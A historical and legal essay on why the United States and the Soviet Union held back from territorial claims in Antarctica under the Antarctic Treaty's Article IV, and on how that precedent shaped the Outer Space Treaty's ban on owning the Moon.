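Armstrong (1950), in *Recent Soviet Interest in Bellingshausen's Antarctic Voyage of 1819-21*, checked the explorer's own account for evidence supporting the new date. On 28 January 1820, at about 69° south, Bellingshausen saw "an icefield strewn with hummocks". On 17 February, farther east, he saw something that was almost certainly land but took it for very large icebergs. The following January he found Peter I Island and the Alexander coast, both of which he called land. The coast later proved to belong to an island, so if Bellingshausen did see the continent, he did not recognise it.

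The remaining evidence was the hummocky ice Bellingshausen had described. In March 1948 the Soviet whaling ship *Slava* came within about 40 miles of his position in clear weather, and those on board reported that the coastal strip there does look like hummocky ice. Armstrong accepted that Bellingshausen might have seen ice-covered land, but thought an ice shelf more likely. He wrote that if the weather had been fine on the day of Bellingshausen's sighting, the Russians might well have been first to discover Antarctica "by two days".

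Russian writers still disagree about how much weight to give this. Ovlashchenko calls Russian priority an indisputable fact. Lukin, in *Россия и США в Антарктике*, says that Russian, British and American sailors discovered Antarctica independently.

Even if Russians had undoubtedly discovered Antarctica first, the Soviet Union would have gained little in law. Armstrong thought that a discovery more than a century old was worth nothing without an official claim to follow it. A state ordinarily keeps its rights when its government changes, so the Soviet Union could have inherited a tsarist claim despite the revolution of 1917, but the tsars had never annexed anything in Antarctica. Kirwan noted that the voyage had aroused little interest in Russia at the time, and that nobody had since done anything to keep the supposed rights alive.

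Geography weakened the case further. The Spectator (1950) pointed out that both sightings of 1820 were off Queen Maud Land, in the sector Norway had claimed in 1939. Alexander Island is in the sector claimed by Britain. A Soviet claim based on discovery would therefore have conflicted with Norway's or Britain's, over coasts where no Soviet citizen had ever wintered. The voyage was a good enough argument for a seat at a conference, and the Soviet Government used it that way.

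### Stations in the Australian sector

The Soviet Union had no presence on the continent until the IGY. It had been whaling in the Southern Ocean since 1946, with a German fleet received after the war, and scientists sailed with the whalers from the following season. Gan (2009) argues in *Red Antarctic*, using Russian and Australian archives, that the 1948 plan and then the IGY gave the Soviet Union the motive and the opportunity to go ashore.

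In October 1954 the Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Belousov told an International Geophysical Year (IGY) assembly in Rome that the Soviet Academy of Sciences hoped to send an expedition to Antarctica. The assembly had asked for as many countries as possible to take part, but the announcement alarmed the US government, and its Operations Coordinating Board set up a working group to keep the Soviet Union off the continent. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, reconstructs this attempt from the letters of the scientists involved.

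Lloyd Berkner, the American vice-president of the IGY's international committee, wanted to hold a planning meeting in Paris on 1 May 1955 and invite only the eight countries that had already announced Antarctic plans. He wanted them to fill the map with stations before the Soviet Academy could formally announce an expedition. To avoid notifying every national IGY committee, he asked the international union for geodesy and geophysics to call the meeting. The union's general secretary, Georges Laclavère, was visiting his tea plantation in Assam and did not see the full proposal until April, by which time the Soviet Academy had joined the union. In June Laclavère sent Belousov the papers for the meeting, now postponed to July, and the Academy took this as an invitation.

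Visa trouble delayed Belousov until the third day, and by then other countries had promised stations at both places the Academy had named. The Americans had promised one on the Knox Coast, in Australia's sector, and the Norwegians one in Princess Astrid Land, in their own. Belousov also asked for the South Pole, where the Americans were going too. He eventually kept the Knox Coast, which was well placed for measurements to match those from Soviet Arctic stations, and reluctantly agreed to build in the interior. Lukin dates the government decree creating the expedition to 13 July, five days after Belousov reached Paris.

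The stations were in the Australian sector because the IGY's coverage had a gap there and other countries had taken much of the rest. One of the Academy's first two choices had been in Norway's sector. It would have been odd for a government planning a territorial claim to let a scientific meeting choose the location.

The first expedition left Kaliningrad on 30 November 1955 and raised the Soviet flag over its main base, Mirny, on 13 February 1956. Australia had hurriedly sent an invitation once it knew the Soviets were coming, and Phillip Law, the leader of the Australian expedition, hoped to reach the coast first and welcome them. Accepting would have implied that the territory belonged to Australia, and the Soviets ignored the invitation.

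Soviet teams pushed inland from Mirny with snow tractors pulling heavy sledges. They opened Vostok, 3,500 metres up near the South Geomagnetic Pole, in December 1957. A year later a party reached the Pole of Inaccessibility, the point farthest from any coast, and kept a station there for twelve days. The return journey covered 4,300 kilometres and took 88 days. Lukin counts seven Soviet stations opened between 1956 and 1958. By the standard of the Greenland judgment, these stations were far better evidence for a claim than Bellingshausen's sighting of hummocks, although all seven were on land Australia had claimed more than twenty years earlier.

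### What American intelligence expected

On 11 February 1958 the American intelligence agencies agreed on Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-3-58, a forecast of how the Soviet Union would react if the United States made a claim or called for a conference. They assumed that the United States would announce its decision around the middle of the year, and that the conference might freeze existing claims and prohibit new ones.

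The analysts thought that science was a major Soviet interest in Antarctica. The programme was larger than economic, political and military needs would explain, and it fitted a long-established Soviet effort to collect data about the whole Earth. Weather records could improve forecasts for farmland in marginal climates and for shipping along the Arctic coast. The analysts knew of no Soviet military activity and thought missile tests or submarine bases unlikely. They believed that prestige also mattered to Moscow, and that it would insist on a position at least equal to any other country's and stay after the IGY.

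They thought a Soviet claim was unlikely under the conditions of the time. A claim in the Australian sector would upset a harmonious working arrangement and immediately start a dispute with Australia and possibly other countries. A claim in the unclaimed sector would also cause trouble. The Soviet Union still lacked a historical basis for one there, although it planned to send ships to explore that coast during 1958.

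Their main argument was that if the Soviet Union reserved all its rights but named no territory, its area of operations "would not be circumscribed by its own actions". A claim would have confined Soviet activity to the claimed territory, or at least encouraged other countries to treat it as confined there. Without a claim, Moscow could also stay out of other countries' quarrels or exploit them, and could pose as a great power with no territorial ambitions in Antarctica.

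The forecast for a conference depended on who had claimed territory before it met:

| Before the conference | Would the Soviet Union make a claim? | Would it attend? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither power has made a claim | Unlikely | Probably |
| Only the United States has made a claim | Possibly, but it would more likely go on reserving its rights | Probably not, and almost certainly not if the conference would freeze claims |
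| The Soviet Union has made a claim (thought unlikely) | Already made | Much more likely than if only the United States had claimed |

The middle case mattered most to Washington. If the Soviet Union attended a conference after an American claim, it could appear to accept the claim. The analysts expected Moscow to denounce the claim as imperialism and ask for a much larger conference or a debate at the United Nations. Many Asian and African governments might support it, and India had already tried to put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda in 1956. If the Soviet Union responded with its own claim, the analysts expected it to cover at least every area Soviet expeditions had explored.

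The analysts thought that even if the Soviet Union attended a conference, it would refuse any status in the resulting regime below that of the seven claimants, and would probably try to have all claims cancelled. It would want decisions to be unanimous, though it might give up a veto if the regime could not control Soviet operations. If the other countries went ahead without it, they expected it to ignore the regime, as it had ignored the claims, and continue its operations.

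The State Department's intelligence director dissented only on the wording about demilitarisation. He thought that if the United States tried to make exceptions, such as for defensive weapons, the Soviet Union would probably refuse to join and might add military elements to its own stations.

### How well does Soviet evidence support the forecast?

The United States soon tested one prediction when, on 2 May 1958, it invited the Soviet Union, which had made no claim, to a conference on Antarctica. The Soviet Union accepted on 2 June and reserved all rights based on Russian discoveries and research, including the right to make claims. The reply was much more explicit than the 1950 memorandum. Lukin observes that the two powers now held almost the same position, since each reserved the right to claim the whole continent as its first discoverer, with the Americans basing theirs on Palmer's voyage.

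The Soviet acceptance shows that the analysts predicted Soviet conduct well, but it is weaker evidence about Soviet motives. A government that had no interest in Antarctic land, or that thought its legal case was too weak to pursue, would also have accepted. The prediction that Moscow would stay away after an American claim remains untested because the United States never made one.

The analysts inferred the Soviet motives from Soviet notes, public remarks by Soviet officials and the expeditions' activities. They cited no Soviet paper that compared making a claim with reserving the right to make one. The reasoning they attributed to Moscow resembles the Joint Chiefs' 1956 argument against a limited American claim. The analysts may have been right, but they may have assumed that Soviet officials thought as American officials did.

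*Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* (Gan, 2009) gives the closest view from inside the Soviet government. It compares two men who helped shape policy in the last months of the Geophysical Year: Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, and Mikhail Somov, the polar scientist who had led the first Soviet Antarctic expedition. The government tried to cut back research in Antarctica as it reconsidered its policy in light of new proposals for international cooperation, but Somov managed to soften the cuts. Gan finds that political considerations did not always win, and that the two sides shared an interest in national prestige.

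This complicates the American picture of a single Soviet Union with mainly scientific interests, a description that fits Somov better than Kosygin's side of the government. The analysts had also thought that Soviet activity might grow after 1958, just when politicians in Moscow were trying to reduce it. The government may have valued the stations partly as a way into the settlement, and wanted to spend less on them once it had been invited. Or it may simply have wanted to save money, as Eisenhower's council had in 1957.

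Gan concludes in *Will the Russians abandon Mirny to the penguins after 1959* that the Soviet Union meant to stay in Antarctica from the day its first expedition landed. The CIA's *Summary of Soviet Activities in Antarctica* (1963) counted eleven fixed stations that the Soviet Union had established since the start, but only four would operate through the coming year.

Yevgeny Tolstikov, who led the third Soviet expedition, made a remark that fits less well with the idea that Moscow prized unlimited movement. He visited the Americans at McMurdo in October 1958, and *Antarctic Research*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the visit, quotes him as saying that each country should go on working in the region of its own IGY programme. Tolstikov was talking about science and may have been speaking only for himself. Still, an informal division of the continent by region would have suited the Soviet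 Union, which could have kept its stations where they were without asking Australia for permission.

No Soviet record of a decision against making a claim appears to be known. The Soviet files that Gan lists for her study of the post-IGY plans include Kosygin's instructions from 1958 and Somov's note on the fifth expedition. Most of the files come from the state economic archive and deal with ships, stations and research programmes. None comes from the Foreign Ministry or the Politburo, which would be more likely to have discussed territory. There may have been no such decision. The Americans had to keep deciding because their officials kept proposing a claim. The Soviet government had started by reserving its position, and if no department pressed for more, it could have continued to do so without ever debating a claim.

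The American explanation is most convincing for 1958, when a boundary might have restricted the movements of Soviet expeditions. It cannot explain the memorandum of 1950, when there were no Soviet stations on the continent. The weakness of the Bellingshausen argument seems a better explanation for that year. The Soviet Union had a case for joining the negotiations but hardly any for owning land, so it asked to join them. It later had a much stronger basis for a claim, but by then claiming land would have caused a quarrel with Australia and added little to what the stations already provided.

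Soviet restraint also depended less on what the United States did than American restraint depended on Soviet actions. If the Soviet Union had made a claim in 1957, the United States would probably have made one too, but the intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would go on reserving its rights even if the United States claimed first.

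## How did the Antarctic Treaty let both powers hold back without giving up their rights?

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep their grounds for a claim, and neither wanted the other to claim first. Twelve governments held 60 preparatory meetings between June 1958 and October 1959, then met in Washington for six weeks to finish the text. They addressed this problem with Article IV, which leaves each government's position on sovereignty as it was when the treaty took effect and stops all of them from improving it.

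### Article IV, clause by clause

The first paragraph lists three things that signing the treaty does not do.

Under clause (a), which concerns claimants, no party renounces its "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". Australia could therefore accept the treaty, which left Soviet stations in its sector, without weakening its claim.

Under clause (b), no party gives up or reduces any basis of claim that it "may have", whether from its own activities, those of its nationals, "or otherwise". The mention of nationals helped the United States, since private citizens such as Ellsworth had done much of its exploring. The words "may have" leave open whether the American or Soviet grounds are valid.

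Under clause (c), signing does not affect whether a party recognizes anyone else's claim or basis of claim. So no government can treat a rival's signature as consent to its own claim, the way Britain had treated Argentina's reply of 1908.

Under the second paragraph, nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any right of sovereignty. The paragraph also bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones during that time.

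| Position in 1961 | What the state keeps | What it cannot do under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant, such as Australia | Its claim | Enlarge the claim, or strengthen it through new activity |
| State with a basis of claim | Whatever grounds it had when the treaty took effect | Make the claim, or add to its grounds |
| State that recognises no claims | Its refusal to recognise them | Use its own new activity as evidence against a claim |

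The United States and the Soviet Union were both in the last two rows of the table. In *The USA, the Antarctic Treaty, and Territorial Claims*, Hinkley (1988) saw the merit of Article IV as sparing both claimants and non-claimants from having to compromise. Hinkley, a US Navy lawyer, had advised the force that supplied the American stations.

Before the treaty, a government that waited risked another state claiming the land first, or building there until it had the better case. The treaty removes the first risk by banning new claims, and the second by preventing activity while it is in force from supporting a claim. Neither rule would have been enough alone. With only the ban on claims, both powers would have had a reason to build stations across the continent in case the treaty ended. With only the rule on activity, both would have had a reason to announce a claim at once, using the grounds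 they already had.

With both rules in force, a country loses very little by waiting. In 1956 Eisenhower had balked at the cost of substantiating a claim, but now the United States could keep its grounds for a claim without spending more.

The treaty binds only its parties. One major Soviet textbook argued that it bound every state, but Hinkley reports that most lawyers disagreed. A state outside the treaty could still try to claim land, though 37 states had joined by late 1988, including China, India and Brazil.

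### A station in Marie Byrd Land

During the International Geophysical Year, the United States ran a station in Marie Byrd Land, which no state had claimed. Each winter it operated there before the treaty took effect strengthened the American basis for a claim. Under the Greenland judgment, an official station could count as a display of authority, and there was no rival claim to the sector. But the United States had not declared an intention to act as sovereign, so the station supported a possible claim without amounting to one.

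It is less clear how much land a state could have claimed on the basis of a single station. The sector covers about 1.5 million square kilometres. Hinkley cites three international decisions from around 1930, including the Greenland judgment, that relaxed the test of occupation for thinly populated land. Critics answer that each decision gave one state a whole island, so the judges never had to decide how far a state's authority extended from a small outpost. Under Hughes's stricter rule, the station would not have supported any claim, because a rotating crew of scientists is not a settlement.

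After the treaty took effect on 23 June 1961, nothing the United States did at the station, such as staying another winter or building a runway, could strengthen a later claim. It could also close the station without losing the grounds for a claim that it had already built up. A Soviet station in the same sector would give the Soviet Union no new rights there and would not weaken those of the United States.

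Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, however old the base it uses. Hinkley sets out an argument that some later activity might still count, because the United States would not be making a "new" claim if it kept using a base from before 1961. This argument overlooks the rule on activity, which is separate from the rule on new claims. The rule on activity would not apply to what a state did after the treaty ended.

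The treaty removed most of the reason to hurry, but some governments still prepared for its failure. A station could be useful if the treaty collapsed, since a state that was already there would be hard to remove. Hinkley doubted that any government would give up its bases just because the treaty had ended. By 1988 the Soviet Union had seven year-round stations spread around the continent, and Hinkley reports a theory that it was preparing to make a claim if the treaty failed. Argentina's president and cabinet once flew to an Antarctic base and proclaimed it the country's temporary capital, though under Article IV this did nothing for Argentina's claim.

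American policy has also continued to value presence. In a 1982 memorandum printed in the U.S. Antarctic Program's *US Antarctic Program Participant Guide, 2008-2010*, President Reagan ordered year-round occupation of the South Pole and two coastal stations. A 1996 White House report, which Muntean quotes, credits this presence with protecting "the U.S. position on sovereignty". That position is that nobody owns any of the continent, and the United States acts on it every day by running a station at the Pole, where the claimed sectors meet. Presence can therefore support the American position even though activity creates no rights. Research also brings influence, because states that joined after the original twelve must do substantial research to get a vote.

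### What each power received

Freezing the claims was only one of the American conditions for signing. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed three others: states had to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, the United States had to have an effective right to inspect all activities there, and scientists had to be free to work.

The treaty met all four conditions. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. Article V bans nuclear explosions. Washington and Moscow both preferred to leave that subject out, according to Hinkley, but the southern hemisphere countries insisted on the ban.

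The Soviet Union could keep its stations in the Australian sector without Australia's permission, and it had the same vote as the United States. It also got an assurance that the Americans would not build military bases on the continent. Both powers could save the money an Antarctic arms race would have cost.

Some members of Congress thought the treaty gave the Soviets too much. At Senate hearings in June 1960, several urged the United States to postpone ratification and claim territory, according to *Antarctic Treaty*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past. Senator Clair Engle deplored the equal position that the treaty gave the Soviet Union. Representative John Pillion argued that the Soviets had no legal basis for any claim. Pillion may have been right, but clause (c) let the United States keep making that argument. The United States did concede an equal vote to the Soviet Union,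 which it had no peaceful way of removing from Antarctica.

### Why inspection mattered

Once Secretary Dulles had accepted that the Soviets would stay, the United States needed a way to know what they were doing. A claim would not have provided one, since Australia claimed the land under the Soviet stations but had no practical way to search them.

Under Article VII, the original parties and any later party with a vote may appoint observers. These observers can go anywhere on the continent at any time and inspect every station and its equipment, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. They may also watch any area from the air. They remain under their own country's jurisdiction while they work, so the host cannot prosecute them for what they do as observers. Each party must also give advance notice of its expeditions, stations and any military personnel it sends.

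A New Zealand editorial, *Antarctic Treaty* (Papers Past, June 1960), called this the world's first international system of arms inspection. It applied to the Americans too. In a 1961 memorandum, U.S. State Department officials advised American stations to keep as few classified documents as possible. Staff were to let a foreign observer see only enough of a secret document to confirm that it was a document.

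States have since carried out more than 60 inspections. The U.S. State Department (2012) announced the first joint inspection by the United States and Russia. Inspections also support the refusal to recognize territorial claims. In a statement on a 2020 inspection, carried in HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*, the State Department stressed that all of Antarctica was accessible "despite territorial claims".

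According to Muntean, no surprise inspection has found a breach of the ban on military activity. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because many stations have never been inspected and their equipment changes. *New Memorandum Elaborates U.S. Engagement in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2024), a note in an international law journal, cites a report that the advance notices are "failing". It also quotes the US Defense Department's concern that equipment at Chinese stations could collect intelligence over Australia and New Zealand. Inspectors may find it hard to establish everything an antenna does just by seeing it.

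### Would a claim serve the United States better now?

Hinkley considered whether the United States should make a claim in Antarctica in the late 1980s, when interest in the continent's oil and minerals was growing and the treaty would soon be open to review. The arguments for a claim were that the relaxed legal test of occupation suited an empty continent, that the United States had the largest programme there, and that a claim might secure access to resources.

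Hinkley nevertheless advised against it, concluding that the United States had "painted itself into a corner". The unclaimed sector was the obvious area to claim, but it was the least valuable and least accessible. Claiming it might also imply that the United States had given up its grounds for claims elsewhere, as the Joint Chiefs had feared in 1956. Claiming the land around McMurdo, the main American base, would antagonise New Zealand, the United States' closest partner in Antarctica. The Soviet Union would respond if the United States took land, and other countries would denounce the claim as colonialism. Many more states could now join a scramble for territory than in 1959.

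Two of these considerations now matter less, but the difficulty of choosing an area remains. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and the parties banned mining in a 1991 environmental agreement, the Madrid Protocol, so a claimant has less to gain.

In 2025 Muntean, formerly the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica, examined what a US claim would involve. The United States would have to leave the treaty, and other countries could respond with claims of their own. It would then have to remove foreign stations from the territory it claimed or charge them rent. American ships and aircraft reach Antarctica through Chile and New Zealand, which have their own claims and might refuse to help. The United States is also short of icebreakers.

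Muntean expects the United States to spend more "to obtain fewer rights". As a former official, he has some reason to defend a policy he helped to run, but the figures support him. American stations have 1,399 beds, more than twice as many as those of Argentina, the next largest. The country with the largest operation probably gains most from being able to go anywhere on the continent.

Leaving under the treaty's own terms would also take at least four years. Since 1991 any party with a vote has been able to call a review conference. If a majority there approves an amendment and it does not enter into force within two years, any party may give notice to withdraw, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later.

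### The 2026 proposal to claim Marie Byrd Land

*From Alaska to Antarctica*, a March 2026 essay in The American Mind, urged the Trump administration to claim Marie Byrd Land by 4 July. Its author, Declan Ganley, argued that China was exploiting the uncertainty over who owns the land. He said Russia and China had announced new stations there together, and would use them as China had used its bases in the South China Sea, building first and daring others to undo the result. He also wanted control of polar sites for satellite communications. Ganley chairs Rivada Networks, which plans a satellite network, so his interest is partly commercial.

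Ganley's essay wrongly said that the treaty stopped existing claims but "did not prohibit new ones on unclaimed land". Article IV bans new claims anywhere in Antarctica. After Daily Maverick's *Former Australian PM Abbott linked to Antarctic land claim pitch* (2026) challenged this reading, a revised version in the Wall Street Journal said that the treaty did not "permanently" bar such claims. This is closer to the text, because the ban lasts only as long as the treaty, but the treaty still bars the United States from claiming land now.

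In March 2025 China and Russia made separate but coordinated announcements of plans for Antarctic stations, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence*. China intends to finish a summer station in Marie Byrd Land in 2027, and Russia wants to revive Russkaya, a base it has had in the unclaimed sector for some 45 years. The treaty allows both projects, but neither can create a right to the land.

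Ganley's argument about possession is stronger. If the treaty broke down, states with working stations in Marie Byrd Land would have an advantage that legal arguments could not easily remove. But the United States can offset that advantage by building its own station there, which the treaty also allows. American scientists already work in the sector every year, around the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. If the United States made a claim, it would put at risk its right to inspect the Chinese stations that worry Ganley.

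### What Washington and Moscow say now

No official American reply to the essay is known, but the administration had stated its policy two months earlier. Muntean (2026) reports in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* that on 22 January the State Department reaffirmed that the continent was for peaceful purposes only and announced a surprise inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. It was the sixteenth American inspection and the first since 2020. The next day President Trump signed a law providing $700 million for polar research and operations, $200 million more than the administration had first requested.

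The fullest recent statement of American rights is a memorandum that President Biden issued in May 2024. It repeats that the United States recognises no claims and is "reserving all its rights" everywhere in Antarctica. The geographer Klaus Dodds told RNZ in January 2026 that Washington might revive a claim by arguing that it had to neutralise a Chinese threat.

In a 1981 statement, the Soviet Union said that it could claim "very considerable territorial rights" in Antarctica but had refrained "in the interests of peace". Moscow's recent language is less direct. Muntean quotes a 2023 foreign policy text that calls for a demilitarised Antarctica of "peace, stability and cooperation", and a 2022 decree that includes research into its resources. The State Department lists Russia, with the United States, as maintaining a basis to claim territory. In September 2026 the Russian journalist Sergei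 Brilev told the Russian news site Vesti that both governments still recognised no claims. Russia does not need to repeat the 1981 statement to keep its position, because Article IV preserves whatever grounds the Soviet Union had in 1961.

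## Why did Washington and Moscow rule out owning the Moon before anyone had reached it?

The United States at first treated the Moon much as it treated Antarctica. It made no claim but did not rule one out. By January 1967 it and the Soviet Union had agreed that no nation could own any part of the Moon, and neither reserved any rights. American papers show fairly well how this happened, but the Soviet evidence is mostly public statements and what Soviet diplomats said in negotiations.

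### Washington keeps the question open

On 6 March 1958, the National Security Council gave up the plan for an Antarctic claim and, at the same meeting, discussed the aims of space exploration. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, gave four motives for a space programme: curiosity, military uses, prestige and scientific research. He did not mention territory. Herbert York, one of the president's scientific advisers, estimated that an effective programme would cost $275 million a year at first and $650 million a year by 1965. Sending a man to the Moon would require a new rocket, which might cost up to $1 billion to develop. In the record of the meeting, which was released with deletions, nobody connects the Moon with Antarctica.

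By August 1958, U.S. officials had connected space with Antarctica. The National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958) cited the Antarctic conference that Eisenhower had proposed in May, and said that if governments could agree on what states were allowed to do in space, problems of sovereignty "may be avoided or at least deferred". It added that, for the time being, the United States "reserves its position" on whether a state could own a celestial body, such as a moon or planet. Unlike in Antarctica, the United States had no basis for a claim on the Moon, so it could reserve only its position on the legal question.

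The same paper showed more concern about Soviet claims than interest in American ones. One of its three security reasons for sending people into space was that the United States might need discoveries of its own to reject Soviet claims to planets that Soviet citizens had visited. It put the earliest possible landing by people on the Moon at some time after 1965 for the Soviet Union and 1968 for the United States. It also listed lunar stations among future military possibilities, mainly for communications and reconnaissance, though they could conceivably be used to launch missiles at the Earth.

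American officials were nevertheless in no hurry to write a rule. The council thought space law should develop gradually from experience. John Johnson, NASA's lawyer, told Congress in March 1959 that it would be unwise to try to settle the matter for good, as the historian Stephen Buono recounts in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025).

### Soviet pennants on the Moon

The question became less theoretical six months later, when the Soviet probe Luna 2 crashed into the Moon on 13 September 1959. It was the first spacecraft to reach another celestial body. According to NASA, it carried Soviet emblems in two metal spheres, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, gave Eisenhower a replica a few days later. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, printed a cartoon of a hammer and sickle planted in the Moon as it floated over the Kremlin.

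Americans disagreed about whether this had any legal effect. The government warned Moscow that the emblems gave it no territorial rights. But Mike Mansfield, the deputy leader of the Senate Democrats, conceded with some qualification that the Soviets would technically have a claim, according to The Canberra Times' *Times Past September 15 1959* (2019).

The Soviet Union did not try to claim the Moon. Alexander Topchiev, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told a televised press conference that the flight would lead to no territorial claims. The N.Z. Press Association's *No Soviet Claims To Moon* also reported the view of Herbert Krueger, a German professor of law, that a symbolic act was not enough. He said a claimant "must have been there" and must be able to keep control. This is the test of effective occupation, which a wrecked probe could not meet.

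Topchiev's statement was also fairly narrow. He was a scientist, not a minister, and he spoke only about this one rocket. He did not say that nobody could own the Moon, or that the Soviet Union would make no claim if its citizens landed there.

In December 1959, sixteen days after the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, American officials wrote in a draft of the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959) that no state had yet taken a position. They added that "serious problems would arise" if a state claimed exclusive rights on a celestial body. They took this sentence almost whole from a United Nations committee's report of that year, changing "could" to "would". *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, by Dembling and Arons (1967), quotes the report. But the final wording of January 1960, in the Council's *NSC 5918* (1959), only directed officials to consider whether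 international arrangements for celestial bodies would be useful.

### From a speech to a treaty

Eisenhower went much further on 22 September 1960, when he asked the UN General Assembly to agree that celestial bodies "are not subject to national appropriation by any claims of sovereignty". He also proposed banning warlike activities on them and, subject to verification, weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He cited the Antarctic Treaty as the model, and argued that agreement would never be easier because no nation yet had interests in space to defend.

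The idea then went into three international texts:

| Text | What it rules out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly Resolution 1721, December 1961 | "National appropriation" of space and celestial bodies | Guidance for states |
| General Assembly Resolution 1962, December 1963 | National appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means | A unanimous declaration, not a binding contract |
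| Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | The same, naming the Moon expressly | Binding on the parties |

Without the words on use and occupation, which first appear in the 1963 text, a state could have built a base without making a claim, then argued years later that its presence had given it title. Article II leaves open some questions about who may take what from the Moon, and *Return to the Moon* (2026) argues that the rest of the treaty may still favour whoever gets there first.

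The Americans decided they needed a binding treaty when a landing began to look close. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that a treaty would be needed within a few years. Within six weeks the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed softly on the Moon and sent back photographs, and the American Surveyor 1 soon did the same. According to Buono, State Department lawyers worried that people might land on the Moon before governments had agreed to ban claims. A department paper warned that such claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth" and restrict research and access.

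President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the General Assembly to put the subject on its agenda. On 16 June both governments submitted drafts that banned claims of sovereignty. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 per cent of the treaty when talks opened in Geneva in July.

The American draft of the treaty applied only to celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The Americans quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with their plans.

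Inspection and tracking stations caused far more trouble. The United States wanted full access to other countries' lunar installations at all times, while the Soviet Union wanted visits "on a basis of reciprocity". The Soviets also wanted any country that let one power track spacecraft from its soil to offer the same to every other party. Gromyko said he feared that America's friends could host American stations and refuse Soviet ones. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that the United States could not force other countries to open their territory, and that if Moscow insisted, the two of them might be the only countries to sign.

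The Soviets dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice. The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously on 19 December. The two governments had argued for months over tracking stations on Earth but hardly at all over land on the Moon, so neither can have thought the land was worth much at the time.

### How far was Antarctica the model?

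American officials had Antarctica in mind throughout. In 1958 they cited the proposed conference on Antarctica, and in 1966 Johnson drew on the finished treaty. Dembling and Arons call the Antarctic Treaty an "obvious precedent" and find provisions plainly based on it in both the American and Soviet drafts of the Outer Space Treaty. Buono finds that the drafters sometimes copied earlier agreements on Antarctica and space word for word.

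They copied much less on ownership. Article II has nothing like the Antarctic compromise over existing claims, and its wording came from the 1963 UN resolution.

The Moon did not need such a compromise, because nobody had claimed any part of it. No claimant like Australia needed reassurance, and there was no dispute like the one over the Peninsula. The Soviet Union had scattered some emblems, and both countries had landed a few machines. If the United States had signed a rule like Article II for Antarctica in 1959, it would have given up what it had gained from expeditions in the 1920s and earlier, whereas on the Moon it gave up only the possibility of a future claim.

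Inspection is weaker on the Moon than in Antarctica because observers on the Moon must give notice and depend on reciprocity. The Outer Space Treaty is also easier to leave than the Antarctic Treaty, since a party can withdraw on one year's notice. A country that withdrew would have no reserved rights to fall back on, but if it had a working base, it could try to argue that the base gave it title once Article II no longer applied. Other countries could cite Dembling and Arons, who argued that state practice since the IGY supported a general rule of customary law against claiming anything beyond the atmosphere except objects launched from Earth. Such a rule could bind a country whether or not it belonged to the treaty.

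### What did each side get out of it?

**Fear of losing the race** is easiest to document for the United States. In 1958 the Soviets had much larger rockets, and York thought the first achievement the Americans could count on reaching before them would probably be a Mars probe in 1962. A rule that binds both sides is worth more to the side that expects to come second. This fear also explains the haste of the 1966 negotiations, because a country that had just landed people on the Moon might have been less willing to sign.

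Fear explains Soviet behaviour less well. The Soviet Union seemed to be ahead when it accepted the principle in 1961, the year it put the first man into orbit, and again in 1963. By 1966 the race was much closer and Moscow may have worried about an American landing, but no known Soviet document appears to give that as a reason.

**The cost of holding a site.** The UN committee of 1959 thought that settlement and large-scale mining of celestial bodies were a long way off and did not need early attention. A claim would therefore have brought no quick return, and governments lost little by giving up the right to make one. But cost alone would not have produced a treaty, because a government that finds land too expensive to hold can leave it alone and reserve its rights, as the United States did in Antarctica in 1956. American officials also seem to have discussed the cost of reaching the Moon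 much more than the cost of holding any of it.

Opposing national ownership anywhere in space was a good way to protect American satellites. In 1958 the National Security Council regarded reconnaissance satellites as critically important, and they would be useless if countries could forbid them to pass overhead. Governments had let scientific satellites fly over during the International Geophysical Year, but the council warned that they might not accept other kinds of satellite, or any satellite after the year was over. A single paragraph of its January 1960 policy covered a right of transit through space, ways to soften foreign reactions to military spacecraft, and arrangements for celestial bodies.

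The connection with the Moon is looser. Adlai Stevenson, Goldberg's predecessor at the United Nations, compared the freedom of space with the freedom of the seas, where ships sail freely past islands that states own. A government could likewise have allowed satellites everywhere while claiming a crater. The officials who drafted the 1959 policy seem to have noticed this, since they wrote that celestial bodies needed "separate consideration".

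**Prestige among new states.** Between 1958 and 1967, United Nations membership grew from 82 to 123, mostly because former colonies joined. Many of them would have seen a claim to the Moon as the start of another empire. In 1958 the National Security Council already wanted the United States to keep its standing as the leading advocate of peaceful uses of space. In the treaty talks, American and Soviet officials promised to explore space for the benefit of all countries, partly to head off demands they liked less.

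The new states and their allies won some of what they wanted. Brazil got the promise of benefits for all moved from the preamble of the Soviet draft into Article I. India failed to get a ban on conventional weapons in space, and governments ignored Liberian President William Tubman's call to pause space exploration for up to ten years. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) write that the powers completely shut out the voices of developing and Indigenous nations. Brazil's amendment shows that this is overstated for developing countries. But the weaker states had little to win on lunar territory, because both powers had included a ban on claiming it in their drafts before the talks began.

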